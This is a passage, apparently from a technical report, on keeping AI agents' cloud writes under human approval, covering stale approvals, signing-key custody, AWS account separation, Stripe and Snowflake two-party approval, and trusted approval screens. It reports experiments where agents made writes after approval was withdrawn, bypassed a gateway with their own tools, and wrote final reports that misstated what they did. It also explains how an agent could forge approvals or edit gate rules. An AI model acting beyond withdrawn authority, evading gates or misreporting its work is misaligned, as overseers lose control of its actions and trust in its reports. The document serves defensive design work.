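An attentive agent might notice on its own that something has changed since the approval. Santos-Grueiro tested this with eighteen small service tasks and five models, whose instructions allowed them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact that the approval relied on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or could query the current status with a tool. The table shows how often the agent then completed the task by making a change it was no longer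 authorized to make.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface refused some runs as possible cyber misuse. Some changes were impossible to detect without a signal, but in 14 of the 36 runs the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change. Every model still went ahead in more than half of those it answered. A notice worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. An agent knows only what was true when it last looked, so notices reduce bad requests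 but cannot replace the final check.

In a second experiment, agents built on the OpenHands toolkit fixed two old bugs in a software library and published the result. The experimenter withdrew the approval for production after the agent had read it. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each ran four times under each condition, while the other two models rarely got as far as publishing. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code, it applied all twelve revoked production writes. When it also checked the approval, it applied none of them and still let through all twelve writes whose approval stood. The first result is expected, since a service that never checks approvals will miss a withdrawal. It is more informative that the refusals did not stop the agents from finding a permitted way to finish: they published to staging in eleven cases, as their instructions told them to, and stopped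 in one.

The approval feature of LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has the same gap. It pauses the agent, shows a person the proposed write, and executes the write on approval without checking whether anything has changed. In 23 runs where the situation changed during the pause, it carried out 28 writes without authority. With Santos-Grueiro's adapter, LangChain refused all 28. A better model would have made no difference, because the model doesn't run between the change and the write. The adapter was sometimes stricter than necessary because it tied each approval to the whole ticket's version, so an edit to a field the agent had never read could void the approval.

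An agent's response to a refusal depends on the explanation it receives. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations for a blocked write that was no longer safe. The models retried the write in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The share fell to 26.6% when the current state was attached, to 5.2% when the message also described the problem as a failed precondition, and to 1.6% when it specified the condition.

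### Proofs and processing time

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that every write in the model has a complete, valid justification at the moment it happens. The proof assumes that every protected write goes through the sink, that the sink checks and writes in one step, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. If a company forgets to list "no load balancer" as a premise, a write can satisfy every theorem and still cut off the company's customers. Proving that each approval was given for the current version also requires assuming that the services sign honestly and never reuse an identifier. For reservations, the proof assumes a limit on clock error. It does not cover crashes, policy changes or the Python code of the actual services.

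CommitGate's median admission check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that made the same checks, so the added time comes from its general-purpose design rather than the checks themselves. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds on a desktop and on cloud machines. Either figure is negligible for a termination that waited three minutes for a person.

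### Re-evaluating early and approving in advance

Commit-time authorisation checks for changes at the last moment. The controller in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) starts checking earlier. It records every fact that an approval relied on and watches an event log. In the paper's example, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 alone, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the claim to $7,200. The controller marks the approval as stale, holds the payment and sends the case to a senior reviewer. It also checks again just before the payment.

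A stale approval remains stale even if the old value returns. If the quiet server received traffic for one minute and then fell idle again, the executor's precondition would pass, but this controller would require a new decision. That is safer, because the traffic suggests that someone plans to use the server. However, the method works only if every relevant event reaches the log before the write, and events in a cloud account can take minutes to appear in its audit log.

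Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 cases they had written themselves, in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. The controller held 14 of the affected actions in time and arranged compensation for the other, which had already gone out. The comparator acted on all 15, but the researchers had designed it never to recheck approvals, and they acknowledge that a policy check at execution could catch many of the same changes. The controller also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the comparator, so it would take more of the reviewers' time.

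*ZeroGate* aims instead to make the final check fast. A reviewing service approves and signs the exact request in advance, while the agent is waiting for something else. A local gate then only has to confirm that the request and the recorded facts still match. In 4,800 writes to Azure's file storage, the 95th-percentile time for the final step was 9.8 to 11.4 milliseconds, depending on how many ran at once. When the review took place at the last moment, it was 25 to 334 milliseconds.

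However, the whole process became slower. With one write at a time, it took 4.3 seconds on average instead of 0.05, mostly because each approval waited while the rest of its batch was reviewed. Early approval also leaves more time for things to change before execution. The gate compares the approval with its own stored copy of the policy and state. If both are out of date, they still match, so the gate misses the change. Approving in advance therefore suits a finished report with a fixed release time better than a server that a colleague might start using.

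### Retries after a lost reply

If AWS's reply to a request is lost, checking the account may not show whether the write happened. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that a query may find no new server because the first request is still in progress, and a second request would then create a duplicate. The executor can wait until the first request must have finished, if the provider states a time limit, or repeat the request in a form the provider recognises as a repeat.

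AWS supports the second approach for many server operations. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, a request to launch a server can include a client token of up to 64 characters. If the request succeeds, repeating it with the same token and parameters returns success without launching another server. If the parameters differ, AWS normally returns an error. The executor can use the manifest's digest as the token so that AWS helps enforce single use. The token prevents repeats only within one region, or within one zone if the request names a zone, so the manifest must also specify the region and any zone.

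Terminating a server needs no token, because AWS treats repeats as harmless by default. Stopping a server is on neither AWS's list of actions that are safe to repeat by default nor its list of actions that accept a token. If a colleague restarts the server after the first request has stopped it, a retry would stop it again.

A retry repeats an approved change, so it should not need a new decision, but the facts must be checked again and the approval must not have expired. ZeroGate's tests included a crash after the gate had used up the approval but before it had sent the request. The gate refused to accept the same approval again, so the test program sent the stored original request before the approval's five-minute limit ran out. The design has no procedure for recovering after the approval expires, so a company would have to start again with a new one.

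Zhu and colleagues tested whether models can handle such situations. In 58 pairs of runs, two locally run models reached a confirmed, safe completion 30 times when a planning program suggested the next step and 9 times when they had only the evidence. Without a model, simple fixed rules and the planner each completed 28 of 37 tasks. That favours putting retry rules into the executor's code rather than leaving retries to the agent.

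### Partial completion and compensation

If a Terraform plan with thirty changes fails at the seventeenth, Terraform does not undo the first sixteen. It records them in its state, which makes the saved plan stale, so the executor cannot run it again. The agent has to produce a new plan for the remaining changes, and the approver has to approve or reject it, because the first sixteen changes alone may leave the system in a condition that nobody reviewed.

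The alternative is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for automated repairs, sorts actions by how the system can recover from a failure. The system can repeat some actions, such as those that have the same effect however often they run. Others need a matching counter-action, so a step that drains traffic from a server must come with one that restores it. The design excludes irreversible actions by default. If a counter-action fails, the system logs the failure and alerts a person instead of trying a further counter-action.

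Compensation, which counteracts an earlier change, is also a cloud write, so the gate's design must specify who authorises it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats permission for an action as permission for its compensation too, if the condition behind the action later fails. This avoids waiting for another approval during a fault. It is reasonable if the manifest specifies the compensation, so that the approver sees both actions. Otherwise, changes that nobody reviewed could be made as compensation.

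The executor also should not try to undo a change (compensate) before it knows what happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists compensation after an unknown outcome as an error, even if the result happens to be correct. If a request to add a server to a load balancer timed out, removing the server "to be safe" might undo a colleague's work. The paper also describes consequences that remain after compensation. If a file store was briefly public, for example, making it private again would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

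For these reasons, irreversible steps should come last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel booking with a refundable flight, a hotel that charges for cancellation, and a confirmation email that can't be unsent. Its system holds back the email until the other steps have succeeded. For the quiet server, the executor would save a copy of the disk, stop the server, and only then terminate it.

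Delaying a step gives its approval more time to lapse, so the executor has to check the approval again just before running the step. Santos-Grueiro ran Atomix with a database that checked the resource's state but not the approval. Atomix correctly waited until each publication was ready, but six of the ten went out after their approval had expired or been withdrawn. When Santos-Grueiro added CommitGate and an atomic approval check in the database, the four authorised publications still went out. CommitGate's first check refused four of the other six, and the database refused the two whose approval was withdrawn after that check.

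## How can approval be kept outside the agent's reach?

Every check described so far fails if the agent can approve its own request. Suppose the company runs its approval service on the agent's machine and keeps the signing key there in a file. The agent could then sign its own manifest for the quiet server. The signature, digest and nonce would all be valid, and the executor would terminate the server.

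Approval has to come from something the agent cannot read, write, call or impersonate. That rules out the machine it runs on, any credentials on that machine and the chat with its user. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that the location of a safeguard matters more than its type. A passkey on a person's phone is an independent check on the agent, unlike one on the agent's own machine.

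### Three conditions for separation

An approval gate separates the agent from the decision if three conditions hold:

1. Every route to the write requires authority that the agent lacks.
2. The agent can neither produce an approval nor answer a request for one.
3. The agent cannot change the gate's rules, code, list of approvers or logs.

The condition about routes is easy to overlook because a gate can work perfectly on the requests it receives. *aiAuthZ* reports a test in which two agent programs had access to an external gateway but kept their own shell, file and web tools. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never called the gateway. *ZeroGate* uses separate credentials for calling the gate, signing approvals and writing to storage, but acknowledges that this does not prove that nobody can bypass the gate. An administrator has to start by listing every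 identity that can terminate the server, then find out who can use or change each one.

A deployment pipeline, which builds and installs software automatically, often belongs on that list. It has its own production credentials, so an agent that can start a deployment can change production without cloud permissions of its own. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* therefore treats starting a deployment as a high-consequence action that needs its own decision. If the coding agent hands a subtask such as writing tests to a second agent, the second agent does not inherit the right to deploy.

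The condition about approvals rules out a "yes" in the agent's own chat, where the agent may be able to post under the user's name. It also rules out codes sent to a mailbox the agent reads and an approval page open in a browser the agent controls. The approver can be a program, as long as the requesting agent cannot write that program's verdict.

The third condition protects the gate itself. An agent that can edit the gate's rules does not need to forge an approval, because it can remove the requirement for approval of terminations. The gate also includes the store of used nonces, since deleting a nonce would make an old approval usable again. An agent that could alter only the logs still could not make an unapproved write, but investigators could no longer tell whether it had made one.

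If one condition fails, the other two do not protect the quiet server:

| What goes wrong | What the agent can do | Why the other safeguards don't help |
|---|---|---|
| An old administrator key is on the agent's machine | Terminate the server directly | The request never reaches the approver or the gate |
| The agent can use the signing key | Sign its own manifest | The gate applies its rules correctly to a valid signature |
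| The agent can edit the gate's rules | Exempt terminations from approval | The broker issues a session without asking anyone |

### A layout with separate AWS accounts

On AWS, a company can put these boundaries between accounts. AWS allows a request from one account to another only if both sides permit it, so an administrator of one account has no automatic power over the next. For the quiet server, the layout could look like this:

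| Account | Contents | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent, under its own role | Reads production data and submits proposals |
| Approval | The approval application, the list of approvers and the signing key | Signs manifests |
| Gate | The broker and the executor, under separate roles | The broker assumes the writer role, and the executor asks the broker for sessions |
| Production | The servers and the writer role | Trusts only the broker to assume the writer role |
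| Logs | Copies of the audit log and the approval records | Receives records from the other accounts |

The agent sends its proposal to the approval application. An approver signs in with their own staff account and accepts the proposal, and the application has the manifest signed. The executor takes the manifest to the broker, receives a session for one server and terminates it. The agent never holds a credential that can sign or write. This is the same division of powers as in Airlock, with account boundaries added.

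A small company could use separate roles in a single account. This keeps approval outside the agent's reach, but anyone who can edit policies in the account can undo the separation, so the company has to guard that permission as closely as the signing key.

### Custody of the signing key

The signing key belongs in a key management service, such as AWS KMS. According to AWS, the private key never leaves KMS unencrypted, and programs must call the service to use it. The caller needs the `kms:Sign` permission in the key's policy, according to the AWS command reference, and the policy can grant it across accounts. Here, the policy should grant it only to the approval application's role. The broker needs no access to the KMS key because it can check signatures with a downloaded copy of the public key.

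KMS prevents the signing key from being copied, but it signs whatever a permitted caller submits. Anyone who can act as the approval application or edit the key's policy can obtain a signature. The application should accept decisions only from a logged-in approver, and the person who manages the key's policy should not be able to sign.

Approvers need no signing permission. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a similar arrangement for its workflow service, Step Functions. The workflow pauses and sends a token to an approval application, which shows a reviewer the pending decision. After the reviewer decides, the application uses its own credentials to return the token with the result. In such a workflow, the agent must have neither the token nor permission to report a result.

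### Organisation-wide denials

The broker's role is not the only one that the agent must be unable to assume. A company's accounts also contain roles for engineers and administrators, and one carelessly written trust policy could open such a role to the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a dedicated role for each type of agent, marked with the tag `PrincipalType: Agent`, and separate sign-in for people. It adds a service control policy, a rule that an organisation applies to many accounts at once, to deny agents any role meant for human operators. A version that recognises the protected roles by name could be:

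```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:iam::*:role/human-*",
      "arn:aws:iam::*:role/admin-*"
    ],
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {"aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent"}
    }
  }]
}
```

If an engineer later writes a trust policy that lets the agent assume `admin-database`, AWS still refuses. Another policy statement can prevent agents from changing roles, policies, signing keys and audit logs. The rule depends on the tag, so the company must make sure that every agent role has the tag and that neither the agent nor whoever starts the agent can change it.

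A service control policy never grants anything. It sets an upper limit on what the users and roles in an account can do, and it binds even the account's root user. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists several exceptions that shape the layout:

- The policies have no effect in the organisation's management account, so no agent should run there.
- They do not restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to work on the customer's behalf.
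- They do not apply to identities from accounts outside the organisation. If a vendor runs the agent in its own account, only the trust policies of the company's roles can keep it out.
- If someone switches off this policy type for the whole organisation, AWS detaches every such policy. Switching it on again does not bring them back.

Because of the last exception, whoever runs the management account can remove the denials. AWS advises against relying only on the agent's own policies, and it is also unwise to rely only on organisation-wide denials. The writer role's trust policy should still name only the broker, so that an agent without a tag cannot assume the role.

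### What the agent must not be able to edit

Much of the gate consists of files, and an AI agent's job is often to edit files. The agent must not be able to change any of the following without an approval at least as strong as the one for the write itself:

- **Permissions**: its own policies, the trust policies of other roles, the signing key's policy and the organisation-wide denials.
- **Rules**: the files that define which writes need approval, and every standing approval.
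- **Code**: the approval application, the broker, the executor and the pipeline that installs them.
- **Approvers**: the list of their names, along with their email addresses, passwords and sign-in devices.
- **Deployment workflows**: the files that tell a pipeline what to run and with which credentials.
- **Records**: the store of used nonces, the approval records and the audit logs.
- **The agent's own settings**: the configuration that determines when it has to ask.

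Deployment workflows need particular care because they are in the same repository as the code the agent works on. On GitHub, they are files in `.github/workflows/` and can have access to secrets. An agent usually proposes its edits in a pull request, which others review before the edits take effect. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes that Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent, makes in that directory. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so by default no workflow runs on its changes until a person approves the run. Since March, repository administrators have been able to switch off that approval for faster feedback, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Administrators should leave it on wherever a workflow can reach production credentials.

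Administrators can let an approval from Copilot, which also writes code, count towards the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and any new commit cancels the approval. Administrators can also choose which files Copilot may approve. They should exclude workflows and the gate's policy files, because otherwise one company's AI could both write and approve a change to the gate.

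Some agent programs protect their own settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex can normally write to its working directory, but the subdirectories `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` stay read-only. These restrictions cover only the local machine, and a user can start Codex without them. *aiAuthZ* goes further by keeping its policy in a database on another host. The agent has no credentials for that database, so it cannot read or change the rules.

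An agent may still propose a change to the gate. For example, it can write a better version of the executor, as long as the people who control the gate review it and install it through a pipeline the agent cannot start.

### Approval with a key on the approver's own device

In the layout above, the approval application signs on the approver's behalf, so anyone who controls the application can forge approvals. If the approver signs with a key on their own phone instead, the application can deliver requests but cannot approve them. The *Agent Authenticator* design (Ganesan, 2026) combines such signatures with a long-lasting description of what the agent may do.

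That description, called the mandate, identifies the agent by a fingerprint of its key. It lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval each time and the mandate's expiry date. It also specifies whether the agent may pass tasks to other agents, which can receive only a subset of its authority. A person signs the mandate's digest with an ordinary passkey, so existing phones and security keys would work.

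A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys and signs requests for it. The authenticator runs on the same machine as the agent or in the agent's cloud environment. The runtime, which starts the agent and manages its network connections, takes each service's address from the live connection, so a planted instruction cannot make the agent sign in to an impostor under the real service's name.

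For the quiet server, the mandate could let the agent read measurements freely but require fresh approval for terminations. A termination would then go as follows:

1. The agent asks the authenticator to authorise the termination of one server.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate allows this action and has not expired.
3. It prepares a record that contains the action, the service's address, a one-time challenge from the service, the mandate's digest and a counter that rises with every signature.
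4. Because the mandate lists terminations as needing approval, it sends a summary of this one action to the approver's phone.
5. The approver signs the digest of the record with their passkey.
6. The service checks both signatures, the challenge, the counter and the mandate, and then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

When the agent reads measurements, the authenticator signs based on the mandate alone, without using the phone. As with a manifest, the approver's signature is valid only for the one action approved.

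AWS does not check such mandates, so the company's broker would have to act as the service in the last step and limit the session to that one server. Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, and the security analysis is informal, with no measurements or machine-checked proofs.

### What secure hardware adds

Ganesan's design keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip. It grades the protection from 0 (keys in ordinary software) to 3 (hardware that also isolates the agent's code). A company can then require, for example, at least level 2 for every production change.

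Secure hardware stops anyone from copying a key, so malicious software can't steal it from a developer's disk and nobody can use it from another machine. But the hardware does not check whether a request is legitimate. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator therefore checks in software that the request comes from a process it started, but someone with administrator rights on the machine can defeat that check. This is one reason to require a signature from a different device for dangerous actions.

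The evidence for a second device is mixed. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, a phone added no measurable benefit over a prompt that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine. But by their analysis, that prompt is no longer independent once an attacker controls the machine. The local prompt may be enough for a company that worries mainly about an agent's mistakes, provided the agent cannot display or answer it. Concern about malicious software on developers' laptops is a reason to use phones.

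*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the approver's passkey for a second purpose, to unlock the credential. The agent requests an operation, the approver authorises it, and a custodian stores the encrypted credential and uses it to carry out the operation. The custodian needs a key from the approver's device to decrypt the credential, so a thief who copies the custodian's storage cannot use the credential. The agent receives only the result of the operation. With such a custodian, the PocketOS agent would not have found a usable Railway token in a file and could only have requested the deletion.

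The custodian still has the decrypted credential in memory during an operation. Yu and colleagues would protect it there with hardware that shields running programs, but they add that such hardware does not by itself authorise any particular operation. Their method suits stored secrets such as Railway's tokens. It is less useful for an AWS broker that runs under a role, because the broker has no long-lived secret to encrypt.

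### Separate channels and separate people

A phone gives the approver a channel that the agent cannot use. The approver may still be the person who gave the agent its task, but that person's approval is often enough. If the agent mistakes production for staging or follows a planted instruction, that person may notice because they never intended the change.

The owner is less likely than a second person to catch the owner's mistakes. An engineer who told the agent to remove idle servers may also assume the quiet server is idle, while a colleague from the payroll team would know it isn't. A second person also helps if an attacker has taken over the owner's account, since the attacker could otherwise instruct the agent and approve its requests. GitHub applies this principle to Copilot in repositories that require approvals, where a user who asks Copilot for a pull request can't supply the required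 approval and another reviewer has to.

Cloud providers' tools for two-party approval predate most agents and restrict administrators. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* describes a service that requires a team to approve certain protected operations, such as those on specially secured backup vaults. In May, AWS (2026) extended it to the import of root certificates for payment systems, so a company can require two or more people to approve an import even if the requester already has all the necessary permissions. For writes the service doesn't cover, a company has to build the two-person rule into its own gate.

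### Snowflake and Stripe

Snowflake, which hosts companies' data, offers a two-party check inside its product. According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, a user who tries a protected operation receives an error message with a request number and has to give a reason. The approvers then vote, and a single rejection ends the request. If enough of them approve, Snowflake carries out the operation only after the requester sends exactly the same statement again within three days. This ties the approval to the text of the statement, but three days is long enough for the facts behind it to change.

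The protected operations affect the account's security and settings, such as switching off multi-factor authentication, granting administrator roles, or changing how long Snowflake keeps deleted data recoverable. Deleting a table is not protected, so an agent with broad rights could delete one without approval, but it would need approval to shorten the recovery period.

The payment processor Stripe has approval rules designed for AI agents. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a customer who creates a restricted API key can tag it as an agent's key, which makes it subject to approval rules without changing its permissions. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists six default rules for tagged keys, covering refunds, subscription cancellations, outbound payments, outbound transfers, payouts and currency conversions. (*API keys* also mentions changes to the account's configuration, which are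 not among the six.) If the agent attempts an action covered by a rule, Stripe returns an error and sends a request to a reviewer, who can decide in the web dashboard or the mobile app.

| | Snowflake | Stripe |
|---|---|---|
| What waits for approval | Operations that the company's policy selects, whoever requests them | By default, six kinds of action by agent-tagged keys |
| Who approves | Named people with multi-factor authentication, and never service accounts | Reviewers chosen by name or by role |
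| Approvals needed | Two by default | One |
| Approving one's own request | Counts by default if the requester is an approver | Not allowed |
| After approval | The requester repeats the statement within three days | Stripe completes the action |
| Without a decision | The request expires after three days by default | The request expires after 14 days |
| Changing the approval rules | Always needs approval | Needs approval only if the company adds a rule for it |

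Snowflake requires two approvals by default, but if the requester is on the list of approvers, their own vote counts as one of them, so only one other person has to agree. If a company lowers the minimum to one and leaves self-approval on, no second person has to agree. Turning self-approval off avoids both problems.

Stripe's rule for single-member accounts shows the difference between separate channels and separate people. Two-party approval requires an approver who isn't the requester, so the sole member of an account cannot set up an approval rule for their own actions. They can set one up for agent-tagged keys, because Stripe counts the agent as a separate actor. The member can then stop an agent's mistaken payout, but nobody reviews a payout that the member makes by mistake or that a thief makes with the member's login.

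Stripe's default approval rules apply only to keys with the tag, and the person who creates a key decides whether to tag it. If the agent can also read an untagged key, the rules don't cover what it does with that key. Administrators can also edit or delete the default rules. A company that relies on them should add the rule that requires approval for changes to approval rules and keep every untagged key off the agent's machine.

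### Who administers the gate

These measures partly move trust from the agent to the gate and the people who run it. A fully compromised gateway defeats the design, as *aiAuthZ* acknowledges, and so does a fully compromised broker in the AWS layout.

But the gate is easier to trust than the agent. The broker and the executor are short programs that accept a few fixed fields. They do not read support tickets or web pages, so a planted instruction has little to work on, and engineers can test every action they support. A company can also divide the power over the gate so that no single administrator has all of it:

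| Administrator of | Power over the gate | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The approval account | Can change approvers or use the signing key | Require a second person for every change, or use keys on the approvers' devices |
| The gate account | Can obtain writer sessions without a manifest | Keep the writer role narrow, and compare every write with the signed manifests |
| Staff sign-in | Can reset a login and act as an approver | Require proof that this administrator can't reset |
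| The management account | Can remove the organisation-wide denials | Admit very few people and no agents, and send an alert about every change |
| The log account | Can delete evidence | Give this job to someone with no other power over the gate |

Writes can be compared with manifests because each session's source identity is the digest of its manifest. A program in the log account can check each termination in the audit log for a matching signed manifest and raise an alarm if there is none. An attacker who controlled only the broker could not forge the signature, because the key is in another account. The audit log can be minutes late, so the comparison detects an unapproved termination but does not prevent it.

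Changes to the gate should require approval. Every Snowflake policy must include a rule that protects the approval settings, and Snowflake advises making this rule at least as strict as all the others. The same rule covers the sign-in settings that determine who can log in as an approver. Similarly, changes made by the administrators of an AWS approval team take effect only after the team approves them. A new team becomes active only when every invited member has accepted.

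Administrators of the sign-in system are easy to overlook because they may not be on the list of approvers, but they can reset an approver's password. To address this, AWS (2026) began in February to send a six-digit code to the approver's registered email address for each vote. The approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. This protection fails if the same administrator controls the company's email or if the agent reads the approver's mail. Snowflake blocks the removal of an active approver and requires approval before anyone changes an approver's password or email address.

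The company can also move its approvers out of the administrators' reach. For its secured backup vaults, AWS describes setting up a second organisation with its own sign-in system, creating the approval team there and sharing the team with the accounts it protects. An attacker who controlled the main organisation still could not vote on approvals. The company has to maintain a second set of logins, which is easier to justify for last-resort backups than for everyday changes.

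Logs need to be checkable against a record that the gate's administrators do not control. In *aiAuthZ*, each log entry includes the previous entry's digest, so editing a single entry breaks the chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole database could rebuild the chain, and nobody would notice unless a copy of the latest digest existed elsewhere. Ganesan's authenticator sends that digest with every signed request, so each service has its own evidence. An administrator of the machine could still stop the authenticator, but that would leave a provable gap in the record.

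### When the gate is down

If the broker fails, the agent in this layout can still read but can't write. This is the right default, because if the agent received standing access whenever the gate failed, anyone who could make the gate fail could let it write without approval. Codex follows the same principle when it sends approval requests to a reviewing agent. If the review fails, times out or returns an answer Codex can't interpret, the action does not run.

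A missing approver stops the agent just as a broken server does. AWS recommends setting a time limit for every request, asking a second reviewer or a manager when it passes, and blocking the operation if nobody answers. If a signed manifest expires during an outage, the agent has to resubmit the proposal.

The people who repair the gate also need access that does not depend on it. If every change to the broker required a session from the broker, nobody could fix the broker when it broke. Snowflake advises having more than one account administrator to avoid such deadlocks. If all the approvers are unavailable, or a faulty policy has locked everyone out, Snowflake's support staff can intervene after a formal request. This break-glass access gives Snowflake's staff some power over the gate. A company should therefore decide in advance who may make such a request, and ensure the agent cannot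 send one in that person's name.

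## Can the approver tell a good change from a bad one?

If the approver approves terminating the quiet server without knowing that it runs the payroll, the signature and every later check can still pass. These checks only compare the write with the approved change, and don't test whether the approver understood it.

Whether the approver notices a bad change depends largely on what the approval screen shows and how many of these screens they have already seen that day.

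### Two screens for the quiet server

The simplest gate passes on the agent's own summary:

> This server has been idle for two weeks and nothing depends on it. Terminating it is safe and will lower the bill. Approve?

The approver can't check any of this, and the text doesn't even identify the server. The gate could instead generate the screen from the manifest and add facts that it looks up itself:

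| Field | What the approver sees | Where the gate gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Lower our AWS bill" | The user's instruction, word for word |
| Target | Server `i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890`, production account, `eu-west-1` | The manifest |
| Effect | Terminates the server and deletes one attached disk | The manifest and the disk's settings in AWS |
| Dependencies | No load balancer. Scheduled jobs: not checked | Its own queries to AWS |
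| Activity | Almost none, except on the last day of each month | 90 days of measurements |
| Reversibility | Permanent, with no copy of the disk. Stopping the server would be reversible | A fixed text for this action and a search for disk copies |
| Agent's account (not verified) | "Nothing depends on it" | The agent |

The approver should trust the generated screen over the agent's summary because the screen describes the manifest, which the executor acts on. An agent that has made a mistake or followed a planted instruction can write any summary, including one about a different server. A screen whose content comes only from code that the agent cannot change is called a trusted display. The agent's account still belongs on the screen because it gives the reason for the change, which the manifest does not contain. If the account is clearly labeled, the approver can also spot contradictions.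 Here, the monthly peak in activity casts doubt on the claim that nothing depends on the server.

An agent's account can be incomplete even if nobody has manipulated the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their action logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are harmless, since few readers want a list of every file the agent opened. But the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. The study covers reports on finished work, so requests for approval may differ.

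The generated screen can also mislead the approver if the gate's queries miss something, so it should distinguish "none found" from "not checked", as the dependencies row does. The company can also put a digest of the screen's data in the manifest so an auditor can later verify what the approver saw.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of the screen matters to human reviewers. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file with an ordinary name and asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

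| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of rearranging those facts is less certain. After adjustment, reviewers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The consequence screen did not help when the problem passed through several intermediate steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

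Hossain and colleagues warn that a summary of consequences gives reviewers one more thing to trust, so they link each statement to the log entries that support it and mark where evidence is missing. The statements in the study were always correct, but in a separate test, the program meant to generate them missed 7 of 120 violations and reported insufficient evidence for 6 more.

### The Verifiable Action Card

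The problem is worse for agents that work in a web browser, because the page supplies the text on its buttons. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button sends the money to a stranger. A confirmation prompt that repeats the button's label would look harmless.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, published in September, describe a confirmation screen that uses neither the page's labels nor the model's text. It works in four steps:

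1. When the agent is about to submit something irreversible, trusted code reads the underlying form and extracts the action, the destination, the recipient, the amount and any file.
2. The code compares the recipient and the amount with the user's instruction. It marks the action as high-risk if the instruction doesn't mention them, or if the user asked only for information.
3. The browser shows these details in its own interface, which the page cannot alter, and makes refusal the default.
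4. As the request leaves the browser, the code compares its recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the request if either differs.

Irshad and colleagues wrote 13 attack scenarios and 11 ordinary tasks, and ran them with five models:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
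| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The label-based prompt hardly helped, even though it asked for approval every time. The card never blocked an ordinary task.

However, no person took part in these tests. A fixed rule acted as the approver and refused everything the card marked high-risk. The 0% therefore shows that the card exposed the attacks in these scenarios, but not that a busy person would heed its warnings. The tests also used only one browser agent, and two of the five models account for 248 of the 293 trials.

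Irshad and colleagues expect the design to extend to programs that send requests to an API, but they did not test this. A cloud gate has an easier task in one respect, because the manifest already lists the action and the target in separate fields. The executor's checks also replace the card's last step. But the card covers only the request and whether its details came from the user. For the quiet server, it would correctly show a permanent deletion of one server but would not mention the payroll. A cloud gate therefore also needs the queries about dependencies and past activity.

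### What current products ask their users

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 widely used agent products in a paper published in May. Fifteen of them ask for approval while the agent is working. Their prompts differ in several ways:

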